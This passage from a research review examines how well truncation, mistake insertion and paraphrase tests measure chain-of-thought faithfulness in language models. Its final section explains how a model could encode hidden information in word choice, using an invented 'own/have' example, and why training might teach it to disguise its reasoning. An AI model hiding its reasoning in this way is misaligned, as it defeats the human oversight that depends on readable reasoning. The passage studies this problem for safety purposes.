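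Work on newer models supports the idea that a question's difficulty for the given model is what matters. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) used a corruption test and found that a model's answers depend more on its reasoning as questions get harder for it.

### Forced answers in reasoning models

All the models above wrote brief explanations when prompted to. Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which often write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer. Researchers can cut this text in many more places. They insert the marker that normally ends the model's reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer, and record how the model continues. The result is called a *forced answer*.

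In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models in the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families answer after every sentence of their reasoning. In 50% to 68% of chains on multiple-choice questions, the answer never changed from the one the model gave with no reasoning. The same was true of only 8% to 31% of chains on maths problems with numerical answers, but of 87% to 99% when the model had to pick a software tool for a job. Across all the tasks, the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its forced answer last changed.

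*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, forced answers usually matched the final answer from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, forced answers began near chance and improved gradually as the reasoning text went on.

Boppana and colleagues also asked a second language model to read each partial chain and report whether it had reached an answer. On MMLU, the forced answers performed much better than this reader at first, and then the reader caught up. On GPQA-Diamond, the two improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, with an average difference in slope of 0.010, compared with 0.505 on MMLU. The contrast between benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.185 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.334 on MMLU.

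Forced answers can stop changing before the reasoning ends, even on harder questions. Datta and colleagues also tested GPQA-Diamond, competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Forced answers changed more often on these, but 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the last change.

The position of the last change depends partly on whether brief changes count. On the numerical problems, GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort switched its forced answer almost 14 times per chain. Datta and colleagues regard most such flips as noise, so they also reported results that count a new answer only if it lasts for several sentences. This rule reduced the switches to fewer than three per chain. In one Qwen3 model, it raised the share of text after the last switch from about 50% to 70%.

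### Measuring probability

Forced answers register a change only when a different answer takes the lead. A sentence that raises the probability of D from 55% to 95% has no effect on a same-answer rate. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, use a version of the truncation test that measures such shifts:

Score of step *i* = log P(answer | question, full chain) − log P(answer | question, steps before *i*)

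The score shows how much less likely the original answer becomes if the model loses step *i* and everything after it. Here are invented probabilities for the TV problem:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of D | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Fall in log-probability | 1.48 | 1.36 | 1.17 | 0.04 | 0 |

Cutting the third and fourth sentences lowers the log-probability of D by 1.17, which makes D about 3.2 times less likely. Cutting only the fourth sentence barely changes D's probability.

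Swaroop and colleagues averaged this score over all the steps in each chain. For Qwen3-8B, which they had fine-tuned to answer accurately, the average was 3.47 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.15 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. This means that cutting the reasoning short made the original answer about 32 times less likely on GSM8K and 1.16 times less likely on StrategyQA, taking the geometric mean.

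The gap between these scores exaggerates the difference in how much the model used its reasoning. A model that is only guessing on a yes-or-no question may still give its eventual answer a probability of 0.5. If the full chain then raises that probability to 1, the log-probability rises by only 0.69. The rise can be much larger on a maths problem with an open-ended numerical answer, because the right number may start with a tiny probability. Comparing scores is safer between questions of the same format.

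### The commitment boundary

In the invented example, one sentence accounts for nearly all of the model's shift towards its final answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for such sentences in the reasoning of three models working on maths, logic and science problems. They cut each chain after every sentence and measured the probability the model gave to the final answer. They call the sentence that produced the largest rise in probability the *commitment boundary*. In the TV example, it is the third sentence, which raises the probability of D by 0.63.

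Every chain has a largest rise in probability, so that rise suggests an abrupt change only if it is much larger than the others. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times as big as the second largest, and most sentences left the probability close to its starting or final value. This suggests that the answer usually emerged abruptly.

The boundary's position varied greatly between models. Gemma 4 often reached it after only 13% to 23% of its reasoning, while GPT-OSS-20B took 43% to 68%. After the boundary, the probability never fell below the midpoint between its values with no reasoning and with full reasoning. Scalena and colleagues call the remaining text *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. But the midpoint is a lenient standard. If full reasoning raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, a dip to 0.6 after the boundary would still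 count as stable.

These results cover only chains in which reasoning clearly helped. Scalena and colleagues discarded chains where the model was right without any reasoning, or where reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. This filtering may explain why they found that the boundary depends more on the model than on the difficulty of the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues found a large effect of difficulty. It removed the questions that a model can answer immediately, which account for much of the contrast between easy and hard questions.

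To check that the two sides of the boundary differ, they altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition maths problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the comparison is somewhat uneven. When the researchers changed text before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so no later text could contradict the errors. When they changed text after the boundary, the model still had the correct earlier working. Even so, corrupting half the numbers in this supposedly idle text changed the answer in 28% of runs. The model was evidently still processing that text, though the false numbers may have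 affected the answer even if the original ones did not.

Scalena and colleagues also found that when GPT-OSS-20B solved the same maths problem several times, its chains tended to pass through the same wrong answers. The typical overlap between two chains was 0.71, where 1 means identical sets, and pure noise would be unlikely to produce that much overlap. Some of the brief flips that Datta and colleagues smooth away may therefore be real candidates that the model evaluated and dropped.

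Other researchers locate the moment of commitment differently. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, who train models to write less after committing, use the first point at which a forced answer is correct. Suppose that a model writes six sentences and that the correct answer is D:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | B | D | B | B | D | D | D |
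| Probability of D | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Parekh and Goyal would place the commitment after the first sentence, leaving five surplus sentences. Datta and colleagues would place it after the fourth, where the answer last changes, leaving two. Scalena and colleagues would place it after the fifth, which brings the largest rise in probability, leaving one. A claim that most of a model's reasoning comes after its decision therefore means little without a definition of commitment.

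### When a token limit does the cutting

Reasoning can also be cut short by accident. Experimenters usually limit how many tokens a model may write, and a reasoning model can reach the limit before it answers.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, encountered this when asking Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model usually recommended walking. Jo tested whether the model did better when it reasoned first, and with a limit of 1,024 tokens it seemed to. Across five versions of the prompt, it answered wrongly in 45% to 95% of the runs with reasoning.

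But 35 of those runs contained no answer that could count as right or wrong, and in 31 of them the model had run out of tokens in the middle of its reasoning. Because runs without an answer didn't count as wrong, they made reasoning look helpful. Jo repeated the runs with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which cut none of them off. The rate of wrong answers rose to between 85% and 100%, the same range as without reasoning, so most of the apparent benefit had come from the token limit.

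An accidental cut could also spoil a truncation test, which compares each forced answer with the answer after the full chain. If the full chain is itself incomplete, the test compares one interrupted calculation with another. Researchers can avoid this by checking that each chain reached the model's own end-of-reasoning marker, as Scalena and colleagues did, and by reporting missing answers separately.

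### Why a stable answer may still need the rest

Suppose a model has finished its reasoning, and it gives the same answer whenever it is forced to answer from the halfway point on. The first half of the reasoning, together with the question, was then sufficient for that answer, but it may not have been necessary. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that a chain can appear sufficient when the model is really answering from the question alone. An experimenter can check for this by also forcing an answer with all the reasoning removed.

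A stable answer also doesn't show that the second half of the reasoning was pointless, because it may have been a check. Imagine that a model answers 100 questions and that its forced answer at the halfway point is right on 90 of them. In the second half of each chain, it goes over its work. It leaves the 90 right answers alone, corrects eight of the ten wrong ones and misses the other two. The second half cuts the model's mistakes from ten to two, even though the forced answer at halfway matches the final answer on 92% of questions.

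On the 90 questions that were already right, neither a good check nor text that only looks like checking would change the answer. Their effects differ only when there is an error to correct, so experimenters should look separately at the chains in which the answer at the cut was wrong and see how often the later text corrected it. A same-answer rate for the whole set mostly reflects the questions that needed no correction.

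Some evidence suggests that later text occasionally matters in this way. Datta and colleagues trained a detector to stop the reasoning based on the network's internal activity. On Qwen3-4B, it saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On the numerical problems, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by roughly four points. Losses this small make early stopping attractive when computing is expensive, but a model that is right 95% of the time makes 40% more mistakes if its accuracy drops by two points.

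The wording after the boundary does little to help readers tell a real check from an empty one. Scalena and colleagues counted sentences that opened with words such as "wait", "but" or "check", which suggest that the model is reconsidering, and found them about as common after the boundary as before it.

A forced answer also may not be a decision the model had already reached, because the forcing prompt makes it choose even if it would otherwise have kept several possibilities open. Scalena and colleagues accept this limitation, and add that later reasoning might affect the model's confidence or its replies to follow-up questions, neither of which they measured. Probabilities help somewhat, since a forced D with a probability of 0.97 is better evidence of a settled answer than one with 0.35. But a model can be confident and still change its answer when it checks.

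The timing of the answer is only one part of faithfulness. Parekh and Goyal separate three questions: whether a model goes on writing after its answer is recoverable, whether the written steps logically support the answer, and whether those steps caused it. They note that a valid proof may end with a long restatement, while a short, invalid argument may stop as soon as it reaches its conclusion. They also assign zero surplus to any chain that never yields a correct forced answer, and warn that this score doesn't make the chain faithful. Truncation directly tests whether the model goes on writing after its answer is recoverable. It provides some evidence about whether the steps caused the answer, but none about whether they logically support it.

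## What does inserting a mistake show?

Truncation only removes text, so it can't show whether a model takes in what a particular sentence says. Corruption comes closer, because if someone changes a figure in the reasoning and the answer changes to match, the model has evidently read and used that figure. But the false figure is also new material, and the result depends heavily on what the experimenter does with the text after it.

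### A false figure in the TV problem

Lanham and colleagues reused the chains of thought from their truncation test. They had a second model, which had not been trained with human feedback, rewrite one sentence in each chain to contain a mistake. The first model then rewrote the rest of the chain from that point.

In the TV problem, the mistaken sentence had 20% in place of 24%. The model then calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%. No option was 6%, and it chose C (4.67%) instead of its original answer, D (7.2%).

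Lanham and colleagues give this as an example of the model picking the option nearest to its result, but 7.2% is slightly nearer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the model had picked the nearest option, it would have answered D again, and the test would have recorded no change even though the model had used the false figure throughout its calculation. A question without answer options would avoid this problem.

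The scores below use the area over the curve, as for truncation, so 0 means that mistakes never changed the answer.

| Questions | Score with a mistake inserted | Increase over the truncation score |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| LogiQA | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| HellaSwag | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.11 | 0.06 |
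| ARC Easy | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The eight sets rank in almost the same order as they do for truncation. Scores are again lowest on the sets where the model does well without reasoning, with a correlation of about −0.95.

All eight scores are higher than the truncation scores. This is probably partly because a mistake can mislead a model, whereas truncation only leaves it with less information. Chance may also contribute, since a fresh continuation can end in a different answer even without an inserted mistake. Suppose the answer changes in 30% of runs with a mistake and in 10% of runs where the model rewrites the same stretch without one. The mistake then accounts for only 20 of the 30 percentage points.

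The quality of the inserted mistakes also matters. Lanham and colleagues estimate that at least 80% were plausible, so up to 20% may have been odd or not mistakes at all. Researchers have since tested models newer than this 2023 model, but have often changed the experimental design as well.

### Editing a finished chain is a different test

Some researchers change one sentence and leave the rest of the chain as it was. If the model still answers D to the TV problem, it may have ignored the 20%, or it may have copied the answer from the last sentence.

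Symbols make the difference clearer. Let s be the original sentence, s′ the mistaken one, and L(s) the text the model writes after s. The answer A depends on both the sentence and the later text.

- With rewriting, the test compares A(s, L(s)) with A(s′, L(s′)).
- Without rewriting, the test compares A(s, L(s)) with A(s′, L(s)).

Statisticians call the difference in the rewriting version a *total effect*, because it includes the sentence's influence through the later text. When the later text stays fixed, they call it a *direct effect*. A sentence can easily have a large total effect and no direct effect. For instance, once the model has used 24% to get 7.2%, it may never need the 24% again.

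To find out whether a step helped to produce the answer, the experimenter should let the model rewrite everything after that step. Editing a finished chain tests only which parts of the text the model relies on when it answers. For many chains, this may be little more than the last line.

### When the last line carries the answer

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this with finished GSM8K solutions, which end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia split each solution into thirds and corrupted one third at a time with changes such as swapping plus for minus or raising numbers by one. Garcia then gave the question and the solution to a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, to get an answer, and ran the same test on solutions without the answer line.

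| Part corrupted | Accuracy with the answer line | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

Corrupting the last third lowers accuracy by 76 percentage points when the answer line is present, but by only 4 without it. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer, and the corruption had changed what it copied. A reader who saw only the middle column would wrongly conclude that accuracy depends entirely on the final steps.

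The 19-fold figure is much less certain than the reduction itself. Without the answer line, corruption turned 18 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right, a net loss of 12 out of 300. If the net loss had been 6, the same calculation would have given a 38-fold reduction. Garcia reports a p-value of 0.022, but this tests whether the remaining 4-point drop differs from zero, not the size of the reduction.

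In another experiment, Garcia varied the working and the last line separately. These are the accuracies for the same model:

| | Right last line | Wrong last line |
|---|---|---|
| Right working | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong working | 95% | 2% |

The last line matters more than the working. When it is correct, the model still answers correctly in nearly all cases with bad working, and good working adds only 5 points. Garcia concludes that the quality of the working hardly matters, but this is true only when the last line is correct. When it is wrong, good working raises accuracy from 2% to 40%. Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model, showed the same pattern, with a rise from 5% to 35%. So these models use the working, at least when it conflicts with the stated answer.

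The position of the wrong answer also matters. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model followed the wrong answer in 59% of cases when it came at the end, but in only 2% when Garcia moved it to a header above the question.

Larger models in the same family followed the wrong last line far less often, in 6% of cases at 14 billion parameters and 1% at 32 billion. Size can't be the whole explanation, because two other models with about 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, followed it in 30% and 48% of cases. In a very small test, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (*Process or Result?*, 2025) also found that some large reasoning models adopted an altered final number.

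### What happens when there is no answer to copy

Garcia also wrote 60 problems with solutions that never state the answer. The early steps identify the relevant quantities, and the later steps calculate with them. Given the intact solutions, the small model Phi-3-mini was right 80% of the time. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered its accuracy to 70%, and corrupting the first third lowered it to 3%.

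Garcia takes this as further evidence that corruption tests detect where the answer is written, not where the calculation happens. But the first third of these solutions contains the quantities the model needs to work out the answer, not the answer itself. A better reading is that corruption tests can detect steps the calculation needs, provided the model has no stated answer to copy.

A truncation test on Qwen 2.5-3B supports the same conclusion. Garcia had the model write its own reasoning for 200 problems and made it answer after each step. It was right on 1.5% of the problems with no reasoning, 14% after two steps, 27% after three and 56% at the end. The model needed to write out its steps to solve these problems, yet corrupting the first or middle third of a finished solution had barely changed its accuracy. Someone who ran only the corruption test might have concluded that those steps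 were unnecessary.

### Three controls, and what they leave open

Garcia proposes three controls for corruption studies:

- **Question only.** Ask the model the question without any reasoning. If it does about as well as it does with the reasoning, a failure to change its answer after corruption says little about the reasoning.
- **Format.** Record where each chain states its final answer. If this is always in the same place, repeat the test with the answer removed.
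- **All positions.** Corrupt early, middle and late steps separately, and report every result.

The question-only control matters most for easy questions. Phi-3-mini got 23% of the 60 written problems right from the question alone, well below its 80% with the solutions, so its results are informative. Qwen 2.5-3B got 8% right without the solutions and 18% with them. With so few problems, that difference could easily be due to chance, so we can't conclude much from its results on these problems.

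Passing the question-only control shows that a model gets something from the solution text, but the format control is needed to find out whether it gets more than the answer. On the GSM8K problems, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 6% from the question alone and 97% with the full solution, but it could have reached 97% just by copying the last line.

Removing the answer line can also disturb a model in unexpected ways. When Garcia replaced the line in some runs with a neutral-looking remark about verifying the computation, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model put a minus sign in front of its answer in 94 of 100 cases. With a plainer replacement, the model's accuracy fell from 61% to 27%, and corrupting the last third now *raised* accuracy by 12 points. Neuropsychologists would call this a failure of subtractivity, since the replacement text had effects of its own.

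To get around this, Garcia looked only at the 76 of 300 problems that the model got right in both formats. On these, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and by 11 without it. But this selects for problems the model could solve without the line. It got another 121 problems right with the line and wrong without it.

Most of the tests also used solutions the model hadn't written. When Qwen 2.5-3B read its own reasoning with a wrong last line, it followed that line in 69% of cases, compared with 63% when it read the supplied solutions, so authorship may not matter much here. All the models were open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and Garcia used only one kind of corruption.

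Garcia presents one of these experiments as a replication of the corruption test by Lanham and colleagues, but the experiment edits finished chains without letting the model rewrite anything. In the original test, the model rewrites everything after the mistake, so no correct answer line is left for it to copy. The two tests are the same only when the mistake is in the last sentence, which states the choice. The criticism is therefore strong against finished-chain studies but mostly does not apply to the original test's 2023 scores.

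### Strokes and blood vessels

Neuropsychologists have made a very similar error with brain damage. To find out which area a function depends on, they often compare scans of patients who have lost the function with scans of those who haven't, testing each point in the brain separately. *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (Mah, Husain and colleagues, 2014) showed that this standard method tends to put functions in the wrong place.

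Researchers used brain scans from 581 stroke patients but simulated the deficits, so that they knew which location caused each one. They picked one tiny location and labelled every patient with damage there as having the deficit. Then they ran the standard analysis to see where it located the function, and repeated this for 90,469 locations. The analysis missed the true location by an average of 15.7 millimetres, which is enough to put a function in a different lobe.

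The errors followed the branches of the blood vessels. A stroke usually damages all the tissue that a blocked vessel supplies, so an area unrelated to speech, for example, may be damaged whenever a nearby speech area is. If strokes damage the unrelated area more consistently than the speech area, the unrelated area will have the stronger statistical link with the loss of speech.

In Garcia's experiment, the answer line corresponds to the relevant brain area and the last calculation to the area next to it. The two are adjacent in every solution, so corrupting the final third always damages both. The effect is then attributed to the calculation, even if the model only needed the answer line.

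Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem because, as *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* explains, the error comes from a consistent bias, not from noise. Repeating the study only reinforces the error. When Garcia tested 1,000 problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, corrupting the last third cut accuracy from 61% to 1%. That drop clearly wasn't due to chance, but it would still be wrong to attribute it to the final calculation.

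Mah and colleagues found that analysing the whole pattern of damage at once helps locate a function. In one simulation, damage to either of two separate areas caused the deficit. The standard method placed the function mostly outside both areas, in another lobe, while a method that considered every location together found the two correct areas. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* also found smaller errors with methods of this kind, using simulations with known answers.

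Researchers can separate the effects of different sentences more easily when they edit text, because they can corrupt the calculation and leave the answer line intact, or do the reverse. They can also corrupt random sets of sentences and estimate each sentence's effect from all the runs together.

### When different lesions give the same map

Neuroscientists are arguing about whether another method, *lesion network mapping*, produces much the same network whatever lesions are studied. Researchers use the method to try to explain why damage in quite different places can cause the same condition. To study epilepsy, for example, they use a reference map of healthy brains to find the regions normally connected to each lesion in people with epilepsy, then combine the results into a single network.

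In January 2026, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues published a critique in *Nature Neuroscience*. According to VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (2026), they found almost identical networks for very different disorders. They attribute this to projecting every lesion onto the same reference map, whose general features then dominate the result. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reports that even randomly placed lesions produced essentially the same network. More than 200 published studies and at least seven clinical trials have relied on the method.

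The method's defenders say they already knew about the overlap and correct for it. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox reanalysed their own data and found that the networks differed between conditions. Siddiqi says the critics left out the tests that check for such differences. Van den Heuvel replies that further tests can't fix a method that draws every network from one map. František Váša, a neuroscientist who doesn't use the method, thinks the truth is somewhere between the two positions.

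Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, tried to settle the matter with a random baseline. They randomly moved each condition's lesions around the brain 10,000 times, keeping their sizes and shapes, and made a map each time. A region counted only if the real lesions were connected to it more consistently than the moved ones were. Plausible regions met this test for visual loss, memory loss and stuttering, such as the visual cortex for visual loss. No region met it for migraine or for artificial lesions.

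These results partly support both sides. Some of the networks seem specific to a condition, but a map can look convincing and still contain nothing beyond what random lesions would produce. The migraine result is hard to interpret because it came from only 11 lesions, which may be too few to detect a real network.

Corruption studies need a similar baseline. Suppose that corrupting the last third of a chain lowers accuracy the most in arithmetic, law and medicine. This might reflect how models reason in general, or it might come from a feature that all the chains share, such as a closing answer line. To learn anything specific to law, a researcher would have to compare legal chains with chains from other fields in the same format.

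### Where in the chain a mistake matters most

Studies from 2026 give different answers to this question, and they differ in what they do with the text after the mistake.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step and deleted everything after it. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples each of GSM8K, bracket matching and PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures. Instead of checking whether the answer changed, they measured the *margin* between the model's raw score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one:

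Loss = 100 × (margin with the full chain − margin with the damaged chain) ÷ |margin with the full chain|

For example, if the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75. A negative loss means the damage made the model favour the right answer more strongly.

On GSM8K, the average loss was about 96 for Llama and DeepSeek-Coder and 61 for Gemma. On PrOntoQA, it was 84 for DeepSeek-Coder, 21 for Llama and −52 for Gemma, which still got 99% of the puzzles right. Gemma evidently did not rely on the reasoning to solve them, and Ye and colleagues think the text may even have distracted it.

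They also report that the loss peaks 70–85% of the way through a chain and that later steps contribute little. But in their own figures, the loss peaks within that range for only three of the nine combinations of model and task. For Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on PrOntoQA, it peaks at the last of the 16 steps, so there is no later decline.

Deleting the rest of the chain also makes it hard to compare mistakes at different positions. In an eight-step chain, inserting a mistake at step 3 also deletes steps 4 to 8, while inserting one at step 7 deletes only step 8. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small loss may only mean the earlier steps were already enough. They could separate the effect of the mistake from the effect of the cut by also cutting the chain at the same place without corrupting anything.

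Jia and Mu used the rewriting design. They corrupted a step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain of thought and had the model continue from there, using only questions it had originally answered correctly. The earliest mistakes led to a wrong answer most often, in 33.5% of cases, compared with 27.4% for those in the middle and 22.5% for the latest.

| Study | Text after the mistake | Where mistakes mattered most |
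|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Left as it was | The last third, if it states the answer |
| Ye and colleagues | Deleted | Between 63% of the way through and the last step |
| Jia and Mu | Rewritten by the model | A quarter of the way through, the earliest point tested |

These findings don't contradict each other. An early mistake can affect everything the model writes afterward, but it has little influence if the correct calculation and answer still follow it. The claim that "late steps matter most" is therefore incomplete unless researchers also report whether they kept the rest of the text or had the model rewrite it.

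### Harder questions and weaker models

Jia and Mu were mainly interested in difficulty. They ran their test on GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The table gives the share of mistakes that led to a wrong answer, with each model's normal accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
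| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Mistakes did more harm to Gemma and Llama on the tasks that were harder for each model. The DeepSeek model was much less affected, despite having the lowest accuracy on two of the three sets, so difficulty is not the only factor. Its developers trained it on the output of a reasoning model, which may have taught it to check its work.

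Jia and Mu had also used different kinds of mistake in different sets. They had changed numbers and operations in the GSM8K problems, but inserted false statements in the other two sets, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right. To find out whether this explained the pattern, they tested the missing combinations on Gemma. False statements in GSM8K problems led to a wrong answer in only 6.5% of cases. Changed numbers in BBH's multistep arithmetic problems did so in 64.5% of cases, 16 times the rate for changed numbers in GSM8K. Making the numerical errors larger or smaller hardly changed the results.

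A check by human readers makes the contrast smaller but doesn't remove it. In a random sample, the rate for BBH was 44% under the original labels and 24% according to two people who read the responses. Some answers marked as wrong had been right. The readers found rates of 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order stayed the same.

Jia and Mu describe reasoning as changing from decorative to load-bearing as questions get harder. That may be right for long calculations, but it is less convincing for some MMLU subjects. Gemma was most easily misled on "global facts", where 53.7% of inserted mistakes led to a wrong answer, and least easily on high-school psychology, at 7.5%. A model that doesn't know a fact may well accept a confident false claim about it. This shows that the model is easy to mislead on that question, but not that it had relied on the sentence the claim replaced.

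### What a changed or unchanged answer means

If inserting a mistake changes the answer, and the experimenter has ruled out random variation between runs, that is good evidence that the reasoning text affects the model's answer. It is weaker evidence that the answer depended on the original sentence, because the false sentence may have had an influence that the true one didn't.

Which answer the model changes to can help show why it changed. In the TV problem, changing 24% to 20% should produce 6%. If 6% were an option and the model chose it, we could be fairly sure that it had multiplied the figure in the text by 30%. If the model switched to B, which was 24%, the edit might simply have confused it. Trying other false figures would make the test stronger, since 10% should give 3% and 40% should give 12%. Consistent results would show that the model calculates from the written figure, but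 not that the reasoning mentions everything else that affected the answer. The false figures should also be ones that the model might plausibly have written itself.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first step of a GPT-4o agent's reasoning and let the agent continue. By Khanzadeh's measure, the answer stayed essentially the same for 96% of science questions, 92% of general-knowledge questions and 20% of maths questions. In one case, the altered step denied that humans cause climate change, but the agent gave almost the same answer as before.

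Khanzadeh counts these cases as unfaithful and describes the reasoning as theatre, but also reports that the agent often spotted the contradiction and went back to its original view. An agent that reads a false statement and rejects it is not ignoring its reasoning, even if its answer stays the same. The numbers are also doubtful, because Khanzadeh gives the sample as 500 questions in one place and 30 reasoning traces in another.

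An experimenter should read what the model wrote after the mistake before treating an unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. If the model corrected the figure, the mistake affected what it wrote. If it carried the false figure through to 6% and then picked D as the nearest option, the mistake changed the calculation, but the answer format hid the change. If it wrote 7.2% without comment, it may have taken the 24% from the question again, or it may have already had the answer before the reasoning began. Asking the question without allowing any written reasoning would help distinguish between these last two explanations, because a model that gets D only when it can write out the calculation probably didn't have the answer beforehand.

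## What does rewording show?

Truncation and corruption test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning text, but they can't show whether it depends on what the text means to a human reader. Every cut to the chain of thought might change the answer even if the model is relying on something we would overlook, such as the choice between two synonyms. The paraphrase test checks for this by changing the wording and keeping the meaning.

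### How wording could carry information

A model's later computation has access to everything the model has written, so any pattern it can write and later recognise could store information. In the TV problem, a model might write "own" if some intermediate result is even and "have" if it is odd, then use that information a few sentences later. A person would see only an ordinary sentence about TVs. If someone rewords "24% own at least four TVs" as "24% have four or more TVs", the figures stay the same, but the verb now indicates an odd result instead of an even one. A model that relied on such patterns should become less accurate after the rewording.

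Lanham and colleagues gave two reasons why training might produce this kind of encoded reasoning. If training rewards right answers but also favours short responses, a model benefits from packing more information into each word. If training penalises certain kinds of reasoning, the model may learn to disguise them.

### Rewording the opening of a chain

In one version of the test, a language model reworded the first sentence of a chain of thought, then the first two, and so on. It wasn't shown the question, so it couldn't use it to steer the reasoning towards the right answer. The model that wrote the original chain then finished the reasoning from the reworded opening and gave an answer. On almost all of the eight sets of questions, it was about as accurate as before, however much of the opening was reworded.

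Only part of each chain was reworded because the end nearly always states the answer. Any accurate paraphrase of "the correct answer is choice D" still names D, so the model can copy that answer whether or not the earlier wording encoded hidden information.

Rewording only the opening also has a weakness. The model writes the rest in its own words, so it can put back any hidden information that it can work out again from the question.

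The result is also narrower than eight sets of questions might suggest. Lanham and colleagues wanted to know whether encoded information explains why reasoning improves accuracy, but reasoning improved accuracy much only on AQuA, so on the other sets there was little gain for a paraphrase to remove. The chains were also short, which left little room for encoded information.

### Training a model on reworded reasoning

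In 2025 Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, tested a reasoning model with much longer chains. It was an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, meaning a copy saved partway through training. Roger's main experiment didn't edit the model's reasoning while it worked, but checked whether another model could learn to reason equally well from a reworded version:

1. Roger collected 10,000 of the model's chains of thought that had led to correct answers on maths problems.
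2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded each chain, following rules meant to standardise the style.
3. Roger took the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not yet had this training in reasoning, and trained one copy to write chains like the originals and another to write chains like the reworded ones.
4. Both copies then solved problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, writing their own reasoning from start to finish.

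If the original wording carried a useful code, the first copy had a chance to learn it and the second did not. But their accuracy was very close. Roger's later calculations imply a gap of about 1.4 percentage points, whereas reasoning as a whole was worth more than 50. (Training on empty reasoning, or on counting from 1 to 3,000, gave poor results.)

Four weaker base models did much worse overall, but again it made little difference which chains they learned from. Results were slightly worse when the paraphraser reworded each chain in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent. This comparison isn't exact, because in the main experiment Roger discarded the roughly 10% of chains whose length changed by more than a quarter, and the chunked version skipped this step.

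The rewording sometimes changed the meaning too. In one chain, the model correctly found that csc 330° is −2 and then double-checked the calculation. The paraphraser wrote "This is wrong" before the check. It also wrote that sin 30° is "about" a half, when it is exactly that. Errors like these should make the reworded chains worse to learn from, so the small gap is, if anything, more impressive.

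Roger also tried to break a code more crudely, by deleting words at random before training one of the weaker base models. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. The drop was about the same for the original and reworded chains, whereas a fragile code in the original wording should have made the drop larger for the originals. Roger regards the result as ambiguous, because base models have trouble learning from badly damaged text of any kind.

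### Rewording while the model writes

A more direct test would reword each paragraph as soon as the model finishes it, so that the model never builds on its own wording. This is closer to a lesion, because it would remove any code in the wording before the model could use it. Roger tried this in some exploratory runs and found that it seemed to distract the model. Asking the model to put its thoughts in tagged blocks, without rewording them, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7 points. A drop in accuracy after rewording could therefore come from the blocks, the unfamiliar style or the loss of a code.

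Rewording again fails to be subtractive, because it introduces an unfamiliar format as well as removing the original wording. One proposed remedy is to make the format familiar by training the model on its own reasoning, split into blocks, before measuring the effect of rewording.

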